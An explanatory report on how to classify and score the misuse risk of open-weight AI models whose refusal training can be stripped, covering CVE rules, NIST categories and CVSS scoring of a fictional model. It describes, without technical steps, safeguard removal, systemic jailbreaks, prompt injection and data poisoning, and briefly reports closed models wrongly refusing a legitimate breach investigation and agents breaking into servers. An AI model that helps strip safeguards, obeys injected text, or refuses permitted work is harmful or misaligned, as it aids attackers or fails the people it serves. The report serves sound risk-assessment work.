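# Rating the severity of misuse of open-weight AI models whose safeguards can be removed

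## What changes when a model's safeguards can be removed?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model answers a prompt. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude is a closed model. Its users send requests to a service that Anthropic oversees, and they can't download the weights.

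The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but withhold the training code and data, and that some attach licences restricting use. These models are therefore not fully open source, though people often call them that. The difference matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model, and a licence won't stop someone who already intends to break the law.

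Publishing a model's weights does a lot of good. People who could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, outside researchers can look for flaws, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones in capability.

The same openness lets other people remove the safeguards that the developer added to keep the model from helping with harm, which makes the model hard to rate. Security teams rate software flaws and AI developers rate dangerous abilities, partly to decide what to fix first and whether to release a model. A rating has to apply to something specific, but an open-weight model can exist in at least two versions, the one its developer published and one that someone else has changed, and they can behave very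 differently.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around a service

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, mostly by training the model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents the company's first open-weight models since 2019, describes models that follow OpenAI's safety policies "by default", meaning as OpenAI shipped them. Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but developers can limit that knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

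Other safeguards are part of a hosted service and run on computers the operator controls. Filters check both prompts and answers. The operator can also ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

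A company that runs its own model can also fix it for all users at once. After outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was downloaded over 3 million times a month and that OpenAI had no comparable way to withdraw.

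A download only has to include the weights. Refusals trained into the weights therefore keep working for anyone who doesn't modify the model. A developer can also publish filters alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think can be very valuable, but users can trivially turn them off. The developer can't monitor use or ban accounts, because users have no accounts. The developer can release a patched version, but nobody has to install it.

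Many open-weight models also run as hosted services, on the developer's machines or a cloud company's, where the operator can add its own filters and bans. If an assessor finds that the hosted version blocks every dangerous request, that doesn't mean the downloaded version will too.

### Jailbreaks and safeguard removal

A jailbreak uses prompts to get past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. The safeguards are back in place in the next conversation, and a company that hosts the model may detect the jailbreak and block it. Jailbreaks can also take a lot of work. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, spent a week on one for Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

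Safeguard removal is a lasting change to a downloaded model that stops it from refusing dangerous requests. The result is a modified model, meaning a copy that someone other than the developer has changed, and it answers these requests without a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of modified models, also distinguishes them from jailbreaks. A jailbreak takes expertise to craft and the provider may patch it, whereas a modified model works without restrictions for anyone who has the file, and they can share it.

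For a risk assessment, the ease of copying a modified model probably matters more than the permanence of the change. One person with some skill removes the safeguards once, and everyone after that downloads the result. Consistent with this, the survey found that the top 20 providers of modified models accounted for nearly 86% of downloads, and that more than half of the models came in a file format suited to consumer hardware. A good jailbreak prompt can spread too, but against a hosted model it works only until the host detects and blocks it. An assessor who asks how much skill removal takes is therefore asking about the few people who make modified models, while the people who use them may need almost no skill.

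Removing a model's safeguards is now quick and cheap. The Financial Times did it to a Meta model in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, for a May 2026 story that the Irish Times ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The vulnerability is also widespread. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and were able to tamper with every one, according to Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Casper and colleagues say that enough effort can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removal laborious.

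Modified copies also appear quickly. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found them less than three days after the release of popular open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. An assessment of such a model can therefore usually assume that modified copies will exist within a week of its release.

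The hardware a model needs and the performance it may lose both slow down people who want to use it without safeguards. The largest models need far more computing power than anyone has at home. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on Tech Against Terrorism's first round of tests, treats this as a logistics barrier and not a safety property, since someone who has the hardware can serve a modified model to everyone else. The same article warns that modified models can show measurable losses in performance, while *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites earlier work in which general performance did not drop substantially. Both can be true because some modifications reduce performance and others don't, so an assessor can't assume either for a particular model without testing the modified copy.

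### How many modified models are there?

Nobody knows how many models have had their safeguards removed. Most of the published counts come from searches of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and each search uses different criteria.

The download figure in the Financial Times story needs the most caution. The story reports a toolmaker's claim that people had used his safeguard-removal tool to make over 3,500 modified models, which users had downloaded 13 million times. These numbers exclude models modified in other ways, and he has an obvious interest in making the tool look popular.

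Also in May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with one type of modification, up from about 600 in 2024 (published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). This roughly tenfold increase is the best evidence of growth because both figures cover the same type of modification.

Later counts are higher, partly because they cover more. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, a November article for the news site Transformer, reports more than 6,500 models under three tags in July 2026. CBS News found more than 8,000 under a single search phrase. CBS News also reports the broadest count, by Tech Against Terrorism, which found that in late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

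Comparing the totals means little because the searches behind them differ, as two older counts show. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* worked from 8,608 repositories found with a long list of keywords that included "role-play". A month later, Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models that could be found with two search words. When these counts are put in date order with the 2026 figures from NPR, Transformer and Tech Against Terrorism, the number of modified models seems to fall for half a year and then more than quadruple over the summer, a pattern that almost certainly comes from the different searches.

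All of these searches count labels. A label doesn't prove that the safeguards are gone, and someone who modifies a model in private has no reason to label it or even upload it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* explains a further problem with counting downloads. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and a person who runs the same model on a fresh cloud machine downloads it again, so 13 million downloads could represent far fewer people. Copies shared outside Hugging Face aren't counted, which causes an error in the opposite direction, and nobody can say how large either error is.

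A model without safeguards can be available without causing harm. Yacine Jernite, who heads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that a model should not be considered harmful just because it does not refuse requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, advanced closed models refused to help with the investigation because they misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models it studied, except for one extremist chatbot.

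That last finding deserves only modest weight. People can run modified models on their own computers, even offline, where the developer can't see how they are used. The evidence that does surface is anecdotal. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended a removal tool to another who wanted to make scam calls. The counts support the claim that modified models are plentiful and easy to get, but they provide very little evidence of how often anyone does harm with them.

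### Severity, likelihood, inherent risk and residual risk

Risk assessors keep these questions apart with a few standard terms.

Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital for a week is equally severe whether a criminal wrote the code alone or had a model write it.

Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period. It depends on how many people want to cause the harm, how many of them are able to, and what stands in their way. Removing a model's safeguards mainly raises likelihood, because it lets more people get help. It can also raise severity if the help lets an attacker carry out a larger attack than they could have managed alone.

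Inherent risk is the risk before any mitigation is counted. For an AI model, it is the risk when anyone can use the model's full abilities without refusals or filters.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting the mitigations that will still work. For a hosted model, an assessor can count refusals, filters, monitoring and bans, each to the extent that testing supports. Most of these no longer apply once a model can be downloaded, and refusals count only against people who neither remove them nor get a copy from someone who has. The residual risk of an open-weight model is therefore much closer to its inherent risk than its documented safeguards would suggest.

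### Model M, a fictional case

Model M is a fictional open-weight model, with fictional numbers, that provides the same case to score on different rating scales.

Suppose the developer of Model M tests it on a set of dangerous cyber requests before release, and the model complies with 2% of them. Someone then removes the safeguards, and the modified copy complies with 97%. When they comply, both versions answer correctly 60% of the time. The best earlier open model, once modified, also complies with 97% of the requests, but only 50% of its answers are correct.

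| | Complies with | Correct when it complies | Correct dangerous answers, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M as released | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Model M, modified | 97% | 60% | 58.2% |
| Best earlier open model, modified | 97% | 50% | 48.5% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For the modified Model M, 0.97 × 0.60 = 0.582, so a person who made 1,000 such requests would get about 582 correct answers, compared with 12 from the model as released.

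The compliance rates are realistic. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 20 modified models complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Two modified models in *Guardrails Under Test* complied with 89% and 100%. Compared with these models, Model M complies with unusually few unsafe requests at release and a typical share after modification.

Compliance alone is a poor guide to harm, so the case also includes a figure for correctness. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, for instance, measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on it. A confident wrong answer counts as compliance but may help nobody. Holding Model M's accuracy at 60% before and after modification is a cautious simplification, since real modifications sometimes make a model worse.

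## Is removing a safeguard a vulnerability, a configuration change or misuse of a feature?

Removing Model M's safeguards raises the share of dangerous requests that it answers correctly from 1.2% to 58.2%. A security team will want to know whether to treat this as a vulnerability, because security teams have routines for handling software vulnerabilities, which get an identifier, a severity score and usually a fix, and other kinds of problem often get none of this.

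The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It authorises other organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, to decide whether a reported problem is a vulnerability and to give it an identifier, called a CVE. Many of these authorities, including OpenAI, make the products they assess.

Under the CVE program's current rules, an owner who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model has made something close to a configuration change, which would not normally get a CVE. Harmful use of the modified model fits better under misuse of a feature, a category that NIST, the US standards agency, described in 2012. A risk assessment should rate the misuse, because the misuse causes the harm. Some similar-looking cases are classified differently, such as a tampered copy that someone passes off as the original.

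### The CVE definition

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability in two clauses. The first covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means nobody alters data or software without permission, and availability means a system works when users need it. The second clause covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

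Safeguard removal fits the clause on confidentiality, integrity and availability badly. Suppose a fraudster downloads Model M, removes its safeguards and has it write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital has lost availability, but the malware got in through weaknesses in the hospital's systems, which may have their own CVEs. The fraudster's copy of Model M leaks no secrets and works when he wants it. He changed its weights himself, on his own computer, so this isn't a loss of integrity in the security sense.

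The clause on security policies is much wider, and most of the case for calling safeguard removal a vulnerability depends on it.

### Safeguard removal under each rule

The remaining rules help numbering authorities apply the definition. Most are recommendations, which leave room for judgement, and a few are mandatory. The August 2026 revision renumbered several of them, so older discussions cite them by different numbers.

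**Security impact (4.1.2).** Numbering authorities should not call something a vulnerability if it has no security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a target less available. An owner who modifies a model gains no further access to it, because he already had full access. He may now get dangerous answers from it, but the knowledge behind them was already in the weights he downloaded, and he gains no access to anyone else's system.

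GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists a case where an AI feature did have a security impact. The flaw was in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. An attacker could copy the contents of a private GitLab issue by prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a model reads. That would expose information that someone else had a right to keep secret, and the flaw received a CVE.

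Under rule 4.1.3.5 (formerly 4.1.3), numbering authorities should not treat "non-default configuration or runtime changes made by an authorized user" as vulnerabilities if the changes are well documented or commonly understood. This rule is the main reason to call safeguard removal a configuration change. Removal is non-default because developers such as OpenAI ship their models with refusals in place, and it is commonly understood by now, with thousands of modified models on Hugging Face.

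Whether the user is authorised is less obvious, because some licences forbid harmful uses. In computer security, an authorised user is normally someone with permission to make changes on the system, and the owner of a computer has that permission. One could argue that a person who breaks the licence has no authority to make the change, but then the same edit to the same weights would be a vulnerability under one licence and not under another, and whether it belonged in the catalogue would depend on the contract.

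"Configuration change" fits least well of the three terms. A configuration change uses an option that the maker built in, whereas removing a safeguard changes the model itself. It is more like editing a program's source code and rebuilding the program. By that comparison, removal still isn't a vulnerability, since a programmer who builds a copy of a web browser without its security warnings hasn't found a vulnerability in the browser.

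**Insecure defaults (4.1.3, formerly 4.1.4).** Numbering authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, for instance when they are surprising or when an attacker can exploit them directly. Model M refuses 98% of dangerous requests by default, so its refusal setting is not insecure. Under rule 4.1.3.4, added in the 2026 revision, numbering authorities may decline to call a default a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known. This largely answers the objection that the editable file is itself an insecure default because every copy of Model M lets its owner remove the refusals. People who download an open-weight model know that they can change it, and many download it for that reason.

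Under rule 4.1.8 (formerly 4.1.9), numbering authorities may treat products modified to be malicious as vulnerabilities. The rule's examples include trojan horses and backdoors. A trojan horse deceives the person who installs it, but most known modified models carry a label such as "uncensored", and the people who download them get what they wanted. The rule therefore suits only copies that deceive their users, such as a copy of Model M that someone uploads under the developer's name after removing the refusals. A modified model built and sold for crime is closer to ordinary malware, and under rule 4.1.7 numbering authorities must not give CVEs to "general purpose deliberately malicious code".

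**Independently fixable problems (4.1.9, formerly 4.1.10).** To decide whether a report describes one vulnerability or several, numbering authorities should ask whether someone could fix each problem separately. If removable safeguards were a vulnerability, a separate CVE for each open-weight model would imply that each developer could fix its own model. Casper and colleagues give good reason to doubt that, because they hold that enough effort can undo any model's safeguards. A single CVE for all open-weight models would make more sense, but security teams would learn from it only that people can edit weights. Under rule 4.2.7, numbering authorities should assign CVEs whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a fix is not itself an obstacle.

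Under rule 4.2.3, a numbering authority must not refuse a CVE solely because the product is an AI model. AI products do get CVEs. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists 29 vulnerability records that cite prompt injection as the weakness.

### If a developer claims that its safeguards resist tampering

The result could change if Model M's developer advertised safeguards that survive modification, as the CVE rules on physical attacks suggest. If a thief can open a stolen phone and tamper with its parts, numbering authorities should not normally call this a vulnerability in the phone. They should do so if the phone has a security feature, a supported claim or a policy that defends it against such an attack. Rule 4.1.4.1 (formerly 4.1.5.1) gives the example of a product that deletes the user's data after several failed logins.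 If a thief can get round that defence, the product has a vulnerability.

The rule applies to models only by analogy, because editing a file is not a physical attack, but the analogy is close. A person who has downloaded a model holds the whole product, just as the thief does, so the maker can rely only on defences inside it. Suppose Model M's developer claimed, with published tests, that removing the model's refusals would take $1 million of computing, and a student then removed them in an afternoon. Companies that had relied on the claim would need to know, and a CVE would be a reasonable way to tell them.

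The rule on evading detection used to give claims even more importance. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advised against treating an evasion as a vulnerability, except in cases such as a product missing a pattern its maker had expressly said it would detect. The 2026 revision moved this rule from 4.1.7 to 4.1.6 and dropped the wording about claims. Its examples of exceptions are now a "fundamentally ineffective" technique and a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation.

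What a developer said refusal training would do still matters, because it determines whether the training counts as ineffective. The current rules also still list violation of a "security policy or claim" among the matters numbering authorities have to judge. Refusal training limits an unmodified model fairly well, and most developers don't promise more. One could call it fundamentally ineffective against a model's owner, given that the Financial Times removed a Meta model's safeguards in under ten minutes.

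This gives developers an incentive to promise nothing about tampering, because tampering then doesn't count as a vulnerability. A developer that builds a stronger safeguard and advertises it may end up with a CVE. CVE counts would therefore be a poor way to compare how easily models can be misused.

### NIST's three categories

LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, a report for NIST, use the word "vulnerability" more broadly than the CVE Program does. They divide vulnerabilities into three categories:

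- A **software flaw** is an unintended error in a program's design or code, such as a failure to check what a user types in.
- A **security configuration issue** involves a setting that weakens the program's security. Users can change the setting through the program itself.
- **Software feature misuse** happens when a useful feature also gives attackers a way to do damage, because the designer trusted people to behave in a way that some of them don't.

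Configuration issues and feature misuse are easy to confuse when users can switch a feature off. LeMay and colleagues distinguish them using two settings in an email program. One turns off HTML, the code that lets an email contain formatting and clickable links. Attackers can use HTML to disguise a link to a malicious website, so turning it off improves security but also removes functions that people find useful. A vulnerability connected with this setting is therefore feature misuse. The other setting turns off a tool that protects against phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. This setting affects only security, so a vulnerability connected with it is a configuration issue.

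Removing Model M's refusals is like turning off phishing protection. In the fictional case, the model stays as accurate as before and loses only its protection, so the removal is a configuration issue, although Model M has no built-in setting for it.

Publishing editable weights is more like allowing HTML. A clinic can edit Model M to make it better at writing medical notes, but a fraudster can also edit it to remove its refusals. The developer has no reliable way to allow the clinic's edits while preventing the fraudster's. It trusted people to use the weights well, and LeMay and colleagues attribute feature misuse to this kind of misplaced trust.

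"Software flaw" is the worst fit. A flaw is unintended and benefits nobody, whereas developers publish editable weights on purpose and many people benefit.

"Feature misuse" is the best single label for a risk assessment. "Configuration issue" describes one owner's change to one file, but most people who use a modified model download a copy that someone else has already changed. "Feature misuse" covers them too, because it describes what the developer released and what anyone might do with it.

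Even this label fits loosely. In the HTML example, the person at risk is the one using the email program, whereas Model M's user is the attacker and the victim may never have heard of the model.

### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for keeping models out of the CVE catalogue. A model's weights do nothing until other software loads them. The surrounding software handles logins, stores data and controls who can send prompts, so NVIDIA argues that vulnerabilities should be recorded and fixed there.

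NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a website's search box, for example. If the website passes them on, the database runs them as its designers intended. The fault lies with the website, which should have checked the text. By the same reasoning, a model that can be jailbroken is working as its training made it work, and the application around it should have caught the prompt.

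To decide whether a model should get a CVE, NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Safeguard removal meets neither criterion. A modified model computes answers from its weights as any other model does, and tests by Waterloo and FAR.AI suggest that the problem is common to open-weight models.

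The database comparison fits a jailbreak of a hosted service, but not a downloaded model. The fraudster who runs Model M on his own computer controls both the model and the software around it, so there is no website operator who should have checked his requests. NVIDIA gives good reasons not to issue a CVE in this case, but there is nobody to follow its advice to secure the application.

NVIDIA is also stricter than the CVE rules about problems that many products share. Under rule 4.1.13, numbering authorities may recognise new vulnerabilities as technology and attitudes change. The rule's examples include cryptographic algorithms that became insecure as computers got faster, which affects every product that uses them. A CVE for such an algorithm is useful because people can switch to a better one. Nobody can yet switch to an open-weight model whose safeguards can't be removed, so NVIDIA's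 conclusion holds for now. It would be weaker if some developers' safeguards were much more durable than others'.

NVIDIA makes one exception, accepting that a model may deserve a CVE if an attacker has poisoned its training data so that it misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned model is a specific set of weights that people can identify and stop using.

### Arguments for treating it as a vulnerability

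Once Model M is on a stranger's computer, its refusals work more like terms of use than a security policy. A security policy governs who may reach or change a protected system, while terms of use govern what people do with a product, and the developer has no system on that computer to protect. The best textual argument for calling the removal of refusals a vulnerability is the phrase "implicit security policy" in the CVE definition. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for malware seems to have such a policy, and someone who removes the refusals violates it. But this reading is far too broad, because it would also mean that a scam email reveals a vulnerability in the email service if the company's terms of use forbid fraud.

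Rule 4.4.3 also supports assignment. If a numbering authority has tried in good faith to reach a clear decision and failed, it should assign a CVE so that people have a name for the "vulnerability-like" issue when they discuss it. This helps only in doubtful cases. The ordinary case of an owner modifying a downloaded model is already settled by the rule on authorised users, but a broken claim of tamper resistance might well be doubtful enough.

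Jailbreaks have appeared in one official list of vulnerabilities. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University coordinates vulnerability reports between researchers and companies. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many services. One of them affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought that their success across so many services raised the risk of an attack. DeepSeek replied that its case was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability".

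The note is evidence that security professionals find it useful to handle a jailbreak like a vulnerability. It is weaker evidence for giving jailbreaks CVEs, because it has a CERT/CC number but lists no CVE. It also provides little evidence about safeguard removal, because several companies responded by changing services they ran, while Model M's developer could not make comparable changes to copies people had already downloaded.

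Most AI companies don't treat jailbreaks as security problems. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined what 264 companies allow outsiders to report. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 90% for traditional security problems, and 36% of the companies had no reporting channel. These figures concern which reports companies accept, and accepting a report is a lower bar than assigning a CVE.

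OpenAI's position matters more than most because it is a CVE numbering authority and has released open-weight models. Its CVE assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers vulnerabilities in software it distributes, which could include a downloadable model. But OpenAI won't assign CVEs for jailbreaks, "policy bypasses" or misconfigurations, so it would probably decline a report that someone had removed the safeguards from gpt-oss.

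Such a refusal would matter but would not be final. The numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a CVE. If it declines and the problem is already public, a supervising organisation, which the CVE Program calls a Root, has to decide. A developer has more power when it says that its own product has a vulnerability, because rule 4.1.1 recommends that numbering authorities agree.

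### The CVE AI Working Group

A CVE Program working group is trying to settle when AI problems should get CVEs. At a January 2025 meeting of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the rules, the group reported that it had surveyed members on which cases they would accept. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the meeting notes. The group was also drafting a series of blog posts and still working out how to use basic terms such as "model" and "system".

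By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the draft concentrated on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The Board hadn't yet decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

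Keller gives a second-hand account of the group's early conclusions in *No CVE, no problem?*, a blog post for the security company Zafran. In this account, a prompt injection that only evades detection generally shouldn't get a CVE, but one that exposes personal data can. Zafran sells security products, so the account deserves limited weight, but it agrees with the current rule on evading detection and with the GitLab case.

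None of this guidance is about removing safeguards from a downloaded model. A separate system might suit such problems better. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes one for AI problems that don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability, partly because showing that a model has a problem takes statistical evidence. One dangerous answer from Model M proves little, since the released version complies with 2% of dangerous requests, but a compliance rate of 97% over many requests is strong evidence that someone has removed the safeguards.

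### Five cases compared

The table applies the CVE rules and NIST's categories to five cases. A deployer is a company that builds a model into its own product.

| Case | Closest NIST category | Would it get a CVE? | Who can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a hosted service | Software flaw | Unlikely, unless the jailbreak also exposes private data or gives access to a system | The company that runs the service |
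| An owner modifies a downloaded model | Configuration issue for the change, feature misuse for what people do with the result | No, unless the developer claimed that its safeguards resist tampering | The developer before release; afterwards, sites that share modified copies and organisations that attackers might target |
| A developer ships a model with no safeguard | Feature misuse | Unlikely if the developer says so clearly, possible if users would be surprised | The developer, and deployers who can add filters |
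| Someone passes off a tampered copy as the original | None of the three | Possible | The site that hosts the copy, and everyone who installed it |
| A customer defeats a deployer's filter | Software flaw | Unlikely for simple evasion, possible for a specific bug in the filter | The deployer |

A jailbreak counts as a software flaw because the developer didn't intend the model's refusals to fail and nobody benefits from the error. The same reasoning applies to a bypass of the deployer's filter. CVE numbering authorities would still probably reject both as evasions of an imperfect safeguard. They would have more reason to accept a specific bug, such as a filter that stops working when a message is too long. The CVE catalogue has a tag for products offered only as hosted services, so a flaw in a hosted filter can get a CVE, although OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs for problems on its own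 servers.

A model with no safeguard counts as feature misuse because LeMay and colleagues include cases where designers know about a weakness and expect a separate control to make up for it. A developer does this when it ships a model without refusals and tells deployers to add filters.

The tampered copy falls outside NIST's categories because someone created the problem deliberately, but LeMay and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of vulnerability exist. A CVE could help most in this case because it would identify a particular file, and people who had installed that file could delete it and download the real one. The warning would be especially useful to a deployer that was unknowingly using a copy without refusals.

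### What the label decides

The label affects who has to act. People expect a product's maker to repair a software flaw and its owner to correct an insecure setting. If an assessor calls safeguard removal only a configuration change, responsibility falls on the person who wanted the safeguards gone. Calling it feature misuse directs attention back to the developer, who can decide before release whether the benefits of publishing the weights justify the risk.

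The classification also affects whether a score exists. The 0-to-10 CVSS scores were designed for software flaws, and NIST published separate scoring systems for configuration issues and feature misuse. A modified model without a CVE has no catalogue record to attach a score to. A security team whose software tracks only CVEs may therefore see no entry for Model M, and would be wrong to treat the missing score as a zero.

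The label doesn't determine how much harm follows. Even for ordinary software, a CVE establishes only that a vulnerability exists, and organisations need other information to decide what to fix first, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said at a July 2026 forum, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). Calling the removal feature misuse wouldn't capture that harm either, because NIST's scoring system for misuse counts only direct effects. When an attacker sends someone a malicious file by instant message, the score includes the file's arrival on the victim's computer but not the damage the file does when it runs. Nearly all the harm from a modified Model M would be indirect in this sense, because it depends on what people do with the answers.

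## What score does a software vulnerability scale give?

Even without a CVE, a security team may want a severity score for Model M to rank the problem against everything else it has to fix. The obvious scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security teams respond to incidents, owns CVSS and publishes its rules.

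Removing Model M's safeguards scores 0.0, 2.3, 4.0 or 6.2 on CVSS, depending on how an assessor reads a few definitions. The rules best support 0.0, but this doesn't mean the modified model is harmless. CVSS measures what an attacker does to a vulnerable system, and the fraudster who modifies his own copy of Model M doesn't attack anyone until he uses its answers elsewhere.

### How CVSS v3.1 works

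CVSS is now at version 4.0, but version 3.1 has a formula that anyone can check by hand. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* divides the main score, the base score, into exploitability (how easily an attacker can use the vulnerability) and impact (how much damage the attack does). An assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and nearly every value has a numerical weight.

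| Metric | What it measures | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote from the system an attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | How much access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
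| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads to systems under someone else's control | Unchanged or Changed (no weight, but it alters the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

When the scope is unchanged, the formula is as follows:

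- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Base score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is 0.0, no matter how easy the attack is. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the same formula. With these weights, exploitability can contribute at most about 3.9 points and impact at most about 5.9.

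A score of 0.0 is labeled None, 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. A committee at FIRST sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with Deloitte & Touche, an accounting and consulting firm, to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those groups. The formula's weights therefore reflect the committee's judgments of severity rather than measurements of harm. The committee tolerated errors of up to 0.5, so a combination of values it considered High can score as low as 6.6, which is labeled Medium.

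### Scoring Model M step by step

Several metrics are easy to score for Model M. The attack vector is Local, because the fraudster changes a file on his own computer. Complexity is Low, because removing the safeguards works reliably. User interaction is None, because nobody else has to take part. The scope is Unchanged if the assessor looks only at the fraudster's computer. Confidentiality and availability are None, because he steals no secrets and the model keeps running. Assessors can reasonably disagree about the two remaining metrics, privileges and integrity.

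A rater could score the privileges metric High, because changing the weights takes full control of the file, or None, because anyone can get that control by downloading the model. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) favours None by analogy, since accounts that anyone can create for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement.

Integrity could be scored None if removing the safeguards counts as an owner changing their own property, or Low if it counts as a limited change that does the system no serious direct harm. FIRST's definition of High includes "a complete loss of protection", which fairly describes a model that used to refuse 98% of dangerous requests and now refuses 3%.

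| Reading | Privileges | Integrity | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner changes his own file and nobody loses anything | Either | None | 0.80 or 2.52 | 0 | 0.0 (None) |
| Removal takes full control of the file and does limited damage | High | Low | 0.80 | 1.41 | 2.3 (Low) |
| Anyone can download the file, and removal does limited damage | None | Low | 2.52 | 1.41 | 4.0 (Medium) |
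| Anyone can download the file, and removal destroys its protection | None | High | 2.52 | 3.60 | 6.2 (Medium) |

For the score of 2.3, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80. Only integrity is affected, so impact is 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. The sum is 2.21, which rounds up to 2.3. CVSS users would record these values as AV:L/AC:L/PR:H/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:L/A:N so that others can check the score.

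Changing the privileges required from High to None replaces 0.27 with 0.85, which roughly triples the exploitability score. The new total is 3.93, which becomes 4.0 (Medium) because the scale always rounds up. Ordinary rounding would have given 3.9, which is Low. An organisation that fixes Medium problems within a month and postpones Low ones would therefore act on Model M sooner because of the rounding rule, even though FIRST tolerates much larger errors in the formula.

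The case for 0.0 is that FIRST tells assessors to count only what an attacker gains or damages by exploiting the vulnerability. In FIRST's example, an attacker who could already read some files gains the ability to alter them, so the assessor scores the loss of integrity but not of confidentiality. Model M's owner could alter every file from the start, so he gains nothing by exploiting it. An assessor who gives 2.3 also contradicts himself by assuming that the owner needs full control of the weights beforehand and then counting his ability to change them as damage.

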